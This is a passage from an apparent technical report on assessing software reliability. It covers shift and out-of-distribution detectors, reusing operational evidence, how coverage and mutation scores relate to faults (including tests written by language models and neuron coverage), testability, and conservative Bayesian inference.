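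Operators of many systems learn of a failure only if a user complains. If they hear about one failure in ten, they need roughly ten times as many uses to notice a given increase in the failure rate. Even with a complete log, they can miss a failure that another one hides. Ladkin and Littlewood require assessors to find these hidden failures too.

### Shift detectors for machine learning

A telephone exchange can record which operation each call used, but photographs aren't labelled with the kind of scene they show, so developers of machine-learning systems need another way to tell whether new inputs differ from old ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early systematic comparison of methods for doing this, called *shift detectors*. It used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

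They altered the new images in various ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The alterations had different strengths and affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. Each detector then examined between 10 and 10,000 images, with a 5% threshold for false alarms. The best method overall ran an image classifier on old and new images and compared the scores it gave to each of the ten classes. It detected the following shares of the shifts:

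| Images examined | Large shifts | Small shifts | Shifts affecting 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 40% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 54% | 66% |

Removing images of one class changes only the mix of images, as in the example with 800 uses. The detector picked up this change 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. An operator who could count the classes directly would do better, but would need the right label for each image.

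Some harmless changes set off alarms. In a collection of photographed objects, the old images showed each object from one side and the new ones from the other. The detectors detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. Even the official division of MNIST into training and test images set off an alarm, apparently because the sixes in one part are rotated slightly. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues checked the classifier's answers on the new images that looked least like the old ones. Somebody still had to supply correct labels for this check, but only for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

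The detectors can also miss harmful shifts. Many different images produce the same scores, so someone could easily construct a shift that changes the images without changing the scores. Rabanser and colleagues thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident, and they did not offer their method as a defence against attackers.

### Judging one input at a time

A shift detector compares whole batches of inputs, so it can't stop the first dangerous one. *Out-of-distribution detectors* are meant to do that by checking each input as it arrives, so that the system can refuse an unfamiliar one or pass it to a person.

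False alarms are a bigger problem here, because most inputs are familiar. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 1,000 inputs, it will flag about 51, of which only one is unfamiliar. If each alarm stops a train, the operator will soon want to turn the detector off.

There are also theoretical limits on what such a detector can learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the task learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

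Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone is provably impossible in general when the two kinds of input can overlap. In the toy shutdown system, a reading of 320 may come from a real rise in temperature or from a broken sensor. If most such readings come from broken sensors, the detector should flag them, and if hardly any do, it should let them through. Training examples from working sensors are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which rule the detector should use.

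Even without overlap, the task is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues found that, for detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital inputs is always finite, but it can be $10^{48}$, and a guarantee about ever larger training sets may not help with any set a developer could collect. The results are more encouraging when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

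Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They showed that several of the impossible cases become possible under a weaker, *non-uniform* definition, in which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. This weaker guarantee is less useful to someone who has to approve a system, because they may not know which case they are in and so how many examples are enough.

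Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect failures. If testers of the toy system used only readings from 301 to 327, a reading of 328 would look almost the same as the tested ones even though the program fails on it, while the program correctly handles a reading of 970, which would look very strange.

### When the alarm comes too late

By the time an operator has logged 800 uses, with C making up 2% of them, C has run about 16 times. C fails in one in 20 runs, so there is a 56% chance that it has already failed. That risk is acceptable if a failure means a lost phone call that the caller can repeat, but not if it means an overdose of radiation.

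Monitoring works best when the system is used often, single failures do little harm and the operator can respond quickly. If one failure could be a disaster, the operator has to block dangerous inputs before the system acts on them, or test the rare classes of input heavily in advance. Limiting the first release to a few users or easy conditions also reduces the harm done before monitoring raises an alarm, but the results apply only to those users or conditions.

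### Adding use to the test record

Use without failures can also strengthen the original claim. If a shutdown system passes 2,000 tests and then handles 2,603 real demands correctly, the total of 4,603 supports a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence, the same as 4,603 tests would. As in testing, the demands must be independent, the profile and program must stay the same, and the oracle must notice every failure. At 10 demands a year, the shutdown system would take 260 years to receive 2,603 demands, while a busy web service might receive as many requests in a minute.

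Raw logs rarely meet these conditions. Söhnlein and Saglietti, of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describe how engineers filtered the records of an automatic gear control. The engineers first chose one function of the software and the inputs that affect it. They then divided the record into sequences whose outcome didn't depend on what came before, and extracted an independent sample that matched the expected frequency of demands. Finally, they checked the sample for incorrect runs. With 46,052 correct runs, they could claim a failure probability of at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence.

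Söhnlein and Saglietti also require the failure probability to be roughly the same for all inputs. The calculation doesn't need this condition if the sample follows the operational profile, but the condition would help if the component moved to a new product, because a different mix of inputs would hardly change the overall failure probability.

When the mix has changed, the operator can use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula with the measured profile and add the logged uses to the tests in each class. In the earlier example, the shift towards C raised the 95% bound from 0.003 to 0.03. After 1,000 uses with the new mix and no failures, the bound would be 0.0027. The new uses alone would give 0.003. The old tests lower the bound only slightly because just ten of them were in class C.

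Old evidence can count for more if there is reason to think the new conditions are no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. Given these beliefs and the car's operating record, they calculate the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the probability of failure is below 0.001.

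With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, this confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failures raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would in this example. Beyond some point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor still has doubts about whether summer is safer. The 90% is a judgement based on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. That comparison could be misleading if the car has trouble with something more common in summer, such as low sun.

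All of this assumes that the software stays the same. The National Research Council committee held that "a modified system is a new system", because a local change can affect parts of the program that nobody edited. In some languages, merely recompiling those parts can affect them. The operator also has to know which version is running. Jackson mentions that after officials certified an electronic voting system in 2003, a different version ended up in the voting booths.

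Frequent updates can make it impossible to collect enough evidence. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out, even the least demanding failure rate in IEC 61508, one failure in 100,000 hours, requires nearly 500,000 failure-free hours for 99% confidence. With monthly updates, more than 600 copies would have to run continuously to reach that total before the next version replaced them.

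A developer may have good reason to think that the new version is better than the old one. For such cases, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues offer a conservative Bayesian way to give the old version's record some weight in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Without such an argument, an update resets the count of successes to zero, but earlier failures still count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) keeps them in the record, following Littlewood and Wright.

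## What coverage measures predict about failures

Many developers have neither an operational profile nor a monitored record of use. They usually do have a coverage figure, for example that their tests ran 85% of the code. The National Research Council committee allowed such figures as evidence where experience had shown that they were related to failure rates. Researchers have studied that relationship since the 1980s and still disagree about how strong it is.

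### Counting what the tests ran

*Coverage* is the share of some set of items that a test suite has exercised. For *statement coverage*, the items are the executable statements. For *branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, they are the outcomes of each decision, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made it come out both true and false. The following lines extend the toy shutdown system with a signal that the sensor is working and a button that lets operators stop the reactor by hand:

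```c
int16_t scaled = reading * 100;
if ((scaled > 30000 && sensor_ok) || stop_button)
    shut_down();
```

One test that shuts the reactor down runs every statement. Branch coverage takes a second test, in which the program leaves the reactor running. The decision contains three *conditions*, the parts that are true or false on their own. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

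| Test | Reading | Sensor working | Button pressed | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 200 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 310 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 310 | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the temperature, tests 1 and 3 only in the sensor signal, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with $n$ independent conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes $2^n$. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. The aviation standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, require full MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft.

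The program passes all four tests with 100% statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, yet it ignores a reading of 328. The faulty line runs in every test but goes wrong only for certain values, and these measures don't track which values have been tested.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. Suppose the specification requires a shutdown whenever the temperature rises by more than 50 degrees between two readings, and the programmer forgot to implement it. A coverage tool has no line to mark as unrun, so it can still report 100%. Coverage can't show that a requirement is wrong either. Testers of the software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw could have reached full MC/DC with tests based on its specification, and the software would have passed.

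A tester can reach full coverage without checking any results, because coverage tools record only which code ran. The statements in a test that check results are called *assertions*. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found, in Java programs, that a test suite's ability to find faults correlates strongly with both the number of assertions and the share of them that the suite runs.

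### Stricter criteria and random tests

One coverage criterion *subsumes* another if every test suite that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, and MC/DC subsumes both. Phyllis Frankl and Elaine Weyuker showed in 1993 that a criterion that subsumes another doesn't necessarily find more faults.

The original toy system illustrates this. Suppose a tester must try one reading on each side of 300 and picks at random among the readings allowed. The higher reading reveals the fault 92% of the time. A more cautious rule might require both readings to be within ten degrees of the limit, since programmers often make mistakes there. Every pair of readings that satisfies the cautious rule also satisfies the looser one, so the cautious rule subsumes the looser one, but readings chosen under it never reveal the fault.

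Most coverage criteria divide the inputs into classes and require at least one test from each. For statement coverage, each class contains the inputs that run a particular statement. In *partition testing*, the simplest version, the classes don't overlap. Duran and Ntafos in 1984, and Hamlet and Taylor in 1990, used simulations to compare it with random testing.

A small calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose that a program fails on 1% of its inputs and a tester can run ten tests, either on ten random inputs or on one random input from each of ten classes. The chance of seeing at least one failure is then:

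| Where the failing inputs are | Random tests | One test per class |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over ten equal classes | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All in one of ten equal classes | 9.6% | 10% |
| Filling a class that holds 1% of inputs | 9.6% | 100% |
| All in a class that holds 91% of inputs | 9.6% | 1.1% |

Partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes, helps only if some class consists largely of failing inputs. It does harm if the failures are in a large class that gets a single test. Frankl and colleagues concluded from the published comparisons that random testing competes surprisingly well with partition testing, though it is seldom better. They added that nobody knew how often the cases that strongly favour partition testing occur in practice.

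Statement coverage is most useful when a statement causes a failure every time it runs but few inputs reach it. Running every statement is certain to reveal such a fault, while ten random tests will probably miss it.

### Finding failures and improving reliability

These comparisons measure the chance of finding a failure, but a user cares more about how often the program fails after the developers have repaired what the testers found. Frankl and colleagues analysed a program with six groups of failing inputs, each removable by a single repair. One group accounts for 1% of use and each of the other five for 0.1%, so the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.015. The testers have six tests, and to reduce the pfd to 0.01 or less they must find either the large group or all five small ones.

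The operational tester draws all six tests from the operational profile. The debug tester has divided the inputs into six classes, one around each group of failing inputs, and runs one test in each class. This tester's chance of finding the large group is 1%. The results depend on how well the tester can find the small ones:

| Testing method | Finds any failure | Average pfd afterwards | Reaches 0.01 |
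|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Debug, finds every small group | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Debug, finds each with 70% chance | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Debug, finds each with 50% chance | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Debug, finds four for certain, the fifth with 1% chance | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

(Frankl and colleagues print 0.0010 where the table has 0.0099, apparently by mistake.)

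A debug tester who finds each small group half the time has excellent intuition, because random inputs from real use would hit one of these groups only once in 1,000 tries. This tester nearly always finds something to repair, and the program ends up slightly better on average than after operational testing. But operational testing is more likely to reach the target, because only one of the debug tester's six tests can find the large group. A suite designed to cover every part of a program has the same weakness if it tests the parts that hardly matter as much as those that do.

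The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another example, with one large group and 19 small ones, debug testing gives a slightly lower average pfd after 400 tests, 0.0023 against 0.0025 for operational testing. After 10,000 tests, the average is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, which almost never finds the small groups.

Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, pointed out that testers have to choose a method before they know which faults a program contains, and a method that works well on average may do badly on that program. In their illustration, the average failure rate after testing is 0.01 with method A and 0.015 with method B. But 4% of the programs tested with A fail more often than once in 40 uses, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those tested with B, so a regulator might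 well prefer B. By allowing for differences between programs, they found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had, though their model was heavily simplified.

### Planted faults and the size of the suite

How far these models apply depends on how real faults are distributed, which only experiments can show. Nobody knows all the faults in a real program, so most experimenters plant some. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change. A test suite *kills* a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, excluding *equivalent* mutants, which behave exactly like the original.

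If the tool changes ">" to ">=" in the toy system, the mutant also shuts the reactor down at exactly 300 degrees, so a test at 300 kills it. If the tool instead changes 30,000 to 30,001, the mutant is equivalent to the original, because no reading produces the value 30,001.

Inozemtseva and Holmes ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They assembled 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. For each program they made 1,000 suites of each size, from three tests to as many as 3,000. They then compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed.

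The rank correlation between statement coverage and mutation score was between 0.81 and 0.95 when suite size was ignored, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the test suites identically. But a larger suite usually covers more code and kills more mutants, whatever its quality. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. It fell from 0.85 to about zero for Joda Time, a date and time library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

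Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured two stricter criteria, branch coverage and *modified condition coverage*, which requires every combination of conditions. Both gave almost the same ranking of the suites as statement coverage. They advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested parts of a program but not as a target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may increase costs without necessarily increasing quality.

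Inozemtseva and Holmes offer only thin evidence against MC/DC. They did not measure it, and even the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, so none of the suites sampled from them came close to the coverage the standard requires. Some older studies of small programs had found that coverage matters mainly at very high levels. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledged this but thought a relationship that appears only above 90% would be useless to most developers. Developers of critical avionics, however, have to reach 100%.

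The study also couldn't measure how well coverage predicts faults that all the developers' tests miss. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that survived the complete suite as equivalent, because checking them by hand would have taken too long. In Apache POI, these made up 35% of all mutants.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath and colleagues, 2014), presented at the same conference, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It points out that practitioners seldom compare many suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know if it is any good. Across 250 Java projects, statement coverage predicted the mutation score well, better than branch or path coverage did, and adding the size of the suite did not improve the prediction. These results can both be right, because a project with 90% coverage probably has better tests than one with 20%, even if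 coverage can't rank two suites of 100 tests each for the same program.

### Mutation scores and real faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that mutation scores might be a good substitute for coverage. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a mutation analysis researcher expressed concern about online discussions of this suggestion. Mutants are artificial faults, so the score is useful only if test suites that kill more of them also find more real faults.

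In the first large study, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults that developers had repaired in five Java programs. Killing mutants correlated moderately to strongly with detecting the real fault, and more strongly than statement coverage did. In 2018 Papadakis and colleagues repeated the comparison on 231 of these faults with random suites of fixed size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done, and found only a weak or negligible correlation.

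Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, tried to resolve the contradictions. Their team included researchers from three of the four studies that disagreed. Part of the explanation is statistical. A suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a score can't reach 1. If a share $p$ of the suites detect the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

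$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. This is 0.80 if half the suites detect the fault, but only 0.58 if 10% or 90% of them do. Researchers who apply the usual labels would call that "moderate", although it is the best result possible.

For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect one fault in the Closure compiler. A random tenth of the pool includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, and at that size the correlation can't exceed 0.56. A fault in a charting library is so easy to find, with 42% of the tests detecting it, that practically every suite detects it and the measured correlation is zero at every fixed size that Chen and colleagues list.

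They also objected to the experiment's design. Developers write a test because some code or behaviour lacks one, and the suite grows as a result; they don't choose a suite size and then pick tests at random. If better coverage is the reason a suite is larger, comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

Chen and colleagues therefore simulated a tester guided by coverage. For each of the 231 faults, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. They did this 100 times per fault and compared the results with random suites of the same size. On average, the suites chosen by coverage were more likely to detect the fault than the random ones, and at least as likely as suites chosen by which mutants they killed. But a tester who uses coverage runs out of goals much sooner than one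 who uses mutants. The best method was to choose tests by coverage until nothing was left to cover and then continue with mutants, which is similar to what Google does.

In the same data, test suites that detected a fault often stopped detecting it when Chen and colleagues kept only enough tests to preserve each suite's coverage. When they instead kept only enough tests to kill the same mutants, most of the reduced suites still detected the fault. Coverage is therefore useful for choosing what to test next, but reaching full coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

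### Defects after release

None of these experiments measured how often a program fails in use. Studies of released software come a little closer by comparing coverage with reported defects. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and its number of bugs after release, even after allowing for code size. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) used 680 data points and found that higher coverage went with fewer defects, but statement coverage accounted for only 2.9% of the variation and branch coverage for 3.6%.

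These weak correlations don't prove that coverage has no effect. Developers may write the most tests for the code they trust least, and popular programs attract more bug reports. But the correlations are too weak to derive a failure rate from a coverage figure. They also measure coverage against the number of reported defects, and a program with one defect may fail more often than a program with ten.

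### When language models write the tests

Language models now write many test suites, and developers often judge these suites by their coverage. The model usually sees the program it is testing. A model that reads the toy system's code could work out that 328 degrees produces no shutdown and write a test that expects none. The test would pass and add to the coverage, but it would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

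In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied 318 Java methods that once contained a real bug. They gave 11 models both the buggy and the repaired version of each method and collected 101,123 tests. When the models had seen the repaired version, coverage and mutation scores helped to identify which models wrote tests that caught the bug, even among suites of the same size. This case matches that of a developer who trusts the current code and wants to catch future mistakes.

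When the models were given the buggy version, coverage was no longer a reliable indicator. Mutation scores don't apply in that case, because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the original program, which excludes the tests that reveal the bug. Only one of the earlier evaluations that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had considered code that might already be wrong. High coverage from tests written by a model is therefore weak evidence about a program whose correctness is in question.

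### Weighting coverage by use

Ordinary coverage gives a line that runs a million times a day the same weight as one that runs once a year. Miranda and Bertolino (2017), in *An assessment of operational coverage*, tried to correct this by using the operational profile. They rank statements, branches or functions by how often each runs in use, then divide them into three equal groups with weights of 9, 3 and 1, from most used to least used. *Operational coverage* is the weighted average of the share covered in each group. A suite that covers two thirds of each of the two less-used groups and none of the most-used group has 44% ordinary coverage but only 20.5% operational coverage.

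They tested the idea on three Unix programs, grep, gzip and sed, with 14 planted faults that their tests could detect. For each program, they invented 500 profiles, drew tests from each, and compared coverage directly with reliability, measured as the probability that the next test would pass. Weighting raised the average rank correlation from 0.39 to 0.45 for branches and from 0.41 to 0.46 for statements, so even weighted coverage correlated only moderately with reliability.

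Coverage stopped rising after an average of about 57 tests, so a tester who relied on it would see little reason to continue past that point. By the rule of three, 57 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most about 0.05.

Miranda and Bertolino also used the weights to choose tests. When they aimed for branch coverage, the average probability of failure left after testing was 0.37% with weights and 0.98% without. The two methods tied for more than half of the individual profiles, though, and the unweighted method did better for gzip. For sed, the suites chosen for function coverage always covered every function that mattered for the profile, but the program still had an average failure probability of almost 14% on the next test.

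### Neurons instead of statements

Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because the network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. One test can cover almost all of its code, whatever the network has learned. "DeepXplore", a 2017 paper that introduced a testing tool for neural networks, proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

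Wiesbrock describes this as a variant of statement coverage and lists several successors. Some researchers looked at how strongly a neuron responds relative to its neighbours. Others devised a version of MC/DC that tests how a network builds complex features from simple ones.

A neural network can fail even after tests have covered all its neurons, just as a program can fail after tests have covered all its statements. Suppose that a network with two neurons replaces the shutdown program. For a temperature $x$, the neurons calculate $h_1 = \max(0, x-300)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-310)$, and the network shuts the reactor down if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is positive. At 315 degrees both neurons are active and the result is $15 - 10 = 5$, so the network passes the test with 100% neuron coverage. From 320 degrees upwards the same two neurons are active, but the network never shuts the reactor down because $2h_2$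 is at least as large as $h_1$.

A neuron that stays at zero in every test is more informative. The weights on its outgoing connections did not affect any result, so the network would have passed the same tests whatever their values. That is a good reason to look for inputs that activate the neuron, but it does not show that such inputs are common or that they would cause failures.

Wiesbrock accepts that tests based on a network's structure can point to systematic errors, but objects that they don't show the network works well enough for its purpose. Some researchers instead count classes of inputs, such as combinations of operating conditions. But their measures, like a plain operational design domain, leave out how often each class occurs.

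Language models add another complication because a neuron produces a separate output for every token of the text. The simplest criterion in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as activated if any of these outputs reaches the threshold, so longer texts are more likely to activate it. If a neuron reached the threshold on one token in 1,000, independently of the other tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would activate it 63% of the time, and at least one of ten such prompts would almost certainly activate it.

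High neuron coverage of a language model may then reflect little more than the amount of text in the test suite, much as high coverage of a Java program may reflect the number of tests. Researchers would have to compare suites with equal amounts of text to find out whether it reflects anything else. The 2026 study describes the use of neuron coverage on transformer-based language models as largely unexplored, so there is little evidence yet that higher coverage goes with fewer failures.

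### Claims that a coverage figure can support

The most credible claim that coverage measures support is that no test ran a particular piece of code. If records from use show that one demand in 100 reaches this code, the tests cannot rule out that it fails every time it runs, which would add 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The developers can then write tests for the code, prove that it is correct, or remove it.

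If the tests are drawn from the operational profile, coverage can also support a claim that a particular statement rarely runs in use. If the tester picks a statement before testing and it doesn't run in any of 4,603 such tests, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than one demand in 1,000 reaches it. A fault there would then add less than 0.001 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). This bound does not extend to all the unrun statements taken together, because demands that reach at least one of them may be common even if each statement is rarely reached.

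Reaching 100% coverage is not credible evidence that a system rarely fails. The four MC/DC tests at the start of this section reached it. Even if someone had drawn them at random from real use, passing all four would show with 95% confidence only that the program fails on at most 53% of its inputs.

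## Combining test results with other knowledge of the system

Eight readings were enough to establish whether the toy shutdown system worked because somebody had read its code. Assessors rarely know a program that well, but they may know how its programmers' mistakes usually show up, or what will take over if it fails. Such knowledge can let the same passed tests support a stronger claim, though the claim then also depends on that knowledge being right.

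### Would a fault have shown itself?

Suppose a company's records show that every faulty shutdown program its programmers wrote failed on at least one demand in 100. A new program passes 500 random demands. From this result alone, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.006. But a program with a fault like the earlier ones would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 500 demands, so the new program may well have no fault.

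The *testability* of a program is the chance that it fails a random test if it contains at least one fault. In the early 1990s Jeffrey Voas and colleagues proposed using it to argue that a program is fault-free. If the testability is at least $h$, a faulty program passes $n$ tests with probability at most $(1-h)^n$, so they took $1-(1-h)^n$ as their confidence that the program has no faults.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, pointed out that people easily mistake this confidence for a probability. Imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults, and a test that faulty programs pass 5% of the time. All 200 good programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. The confidence is 95%, yet a program that has passed has only a 29% chance of being fault-free. To calculate that chance, an assessor also needs the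 probability $\theta$ that the program had no faults before testing:

$$P(\text{no faults} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-h)^n}$$

Testability is hard to measure. Voas planted simple faults and recorded how often they caused failures, but real faults can be much subtler. In the toy system, a tester might change the limit from 30,000 to 31,000, so the program ignores readings from 301 to 310. If ordinary demands are spread evenly between 301 and 327, this planted fault causes a failure on about 37% of them. A tester who concluded from such faults that $h$ is at least 0.3 would have 99.9% confidence after 20 passes, even though the real fault causes a failure on only one demand in 1,000. Bertolino and Strigini thought planted faults might be realistic for small procedures. In large, mature systems, many failures come from mismatches between modules, which are hard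 to imitate. Testability also falls as debugging removes the most visible faults.

Voas and colleagues went further and advised developers to design software that is more likely to fail if it has a fault. Bertolino and Strigini warned that this can be dangerous, because any fault that survives testing will then cause more failures in use. Their formulas give the following results for a program that had a 10% chance of being fault-free and has passed 1,000 realistic tests:

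| Testability | Chance of no faults | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11% | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 23% | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.000004 |

Raising a program's testability from 0.0001 to 0.001 would make the program more likely to be fault-free after testing, but also about nine times less reliable on average. Only a much larger increase would improve its average reliability.

A safer way is to improve the oracle. At 970 degrees the toy system correctly shuts the reactor down, but the number in its memory is wrong. An oracle that also checks this number would reveal the fault without making the program fail more often. But if developers remove such checks before release, they ship a different program from the one they tested. Bertolino and Strigini suggested leaving the checks in, or running both versions on the same inputs and investigating any difference.

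### The chance that a program has no faults

An assessor who doesn't know the testability can still use the prior chance $\theta$ to make a weaker claim, that the pfd is below some value $p$. The claim is true if the program has no faults, and also if it has faults that cause failures less often than $p$. It is false only if the pfd is $p$ or more, and such a program passes $n$ random demands with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. In the worst case, every faulty program has a pfd of exactly $p$. The probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

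$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For a pfd below 0.001, this gives:

| Prior chance of no faults | After 1,000 passes | After 4,600 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 23% | 92% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

If an assessor starts with even odds, 4,600 passed tests raise the probability to 99%, equal to the classical confidence. An assessor who starts with a 1% chance would need about 9,200 passed tests to reach 99%.

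The chance that a program has no faults matters most when the program will run for a long time. Bertolino and Strigini consider a program that runs 20 times a second for ten years, or about 6 billion times. If it has a 99% chance of having no faults, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing. If it could not be fault-free, the same assurance would require a failure probability per run below about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, which nobody could show by testing.

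Evidence that a system is correct can also improve shorter forecasts. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method for combining such evidence with evidence about failures. With a uniform prior, a system that has passed 4,602 tests has only about an even chance of passing another 4,602. If it had a 50% chance of being fault-free before testing, its chance of passing those further tests is at least 83%, whatever the assessor believes about the faults it might have.

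All this depends on $\theta$, which an assessor might estimate from the record of comparable programs, or from a formal proof and the past success of such proofs. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines a *perfect* program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment, and considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software. For a language model or an operating system, $\theta$ is practically zero, so the formula adds no assurance beyond what the tests provide.

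A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so like a test with a faulty oracle, it can't reveal a mistake in the specification such as the one at Warsaw. It is also hard to check whether following a demanding standard makes faults unlikely. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, noted that good safety-critical software should show no faults after completion and no failures in use, so researchers can't judge a standard by how far it reduces them. He proposed experiments to test the theory that following a standard justifies confidence that the software is free of faults, and that this confidence supports a forecast of failure-free operation.

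### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

The bound in the last table is the worst case consistent with what the assessor has stated. Calculating such a bound is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible range of pfd values, which few experts can supply. The conservative method needs only one or two beliefs from them, and gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

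Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced it to examine an argument they had met during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. People seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of a pfd below 0.0001, so a claim of 0.001 was cautious enough to treat as certain. Before any testing, this argument nearly always fails. If an expert says only that they are 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, then in the worst case there is a 1% chance that the program fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105. For the Sizewell argument to work, the expert would have needed 99.91% confidence that the pfd was below 0.0001.

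A few passed tests quickly lower the worst case, because a program that fails every time can't pass even one. After 50 passes, the worst case for the expert with 99% confidence falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057. But it can never fall below 0.0005, because the expert has said only that the pfd is probably below that value, and in the worst case the pfd equals it. If the expert also gives the program a 50% chance of having no faults, 5,000 passes reduce the worst case to about 0.00004. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would find it easier to justify a belief that a program has no faults than a belief that it has a tiny but non-zero pfd, since they can point to a simple design and a proof.

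*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* stresses that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. An assessor who has found the worst prior for the next demand has to repeat the calculation to forecast the next 400 demands. The method also assumes that the stated beliefs are true. If the expert was 99% confident but should have been only 90% confident, the result is no longer conservative.

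### Doubts about independent tests

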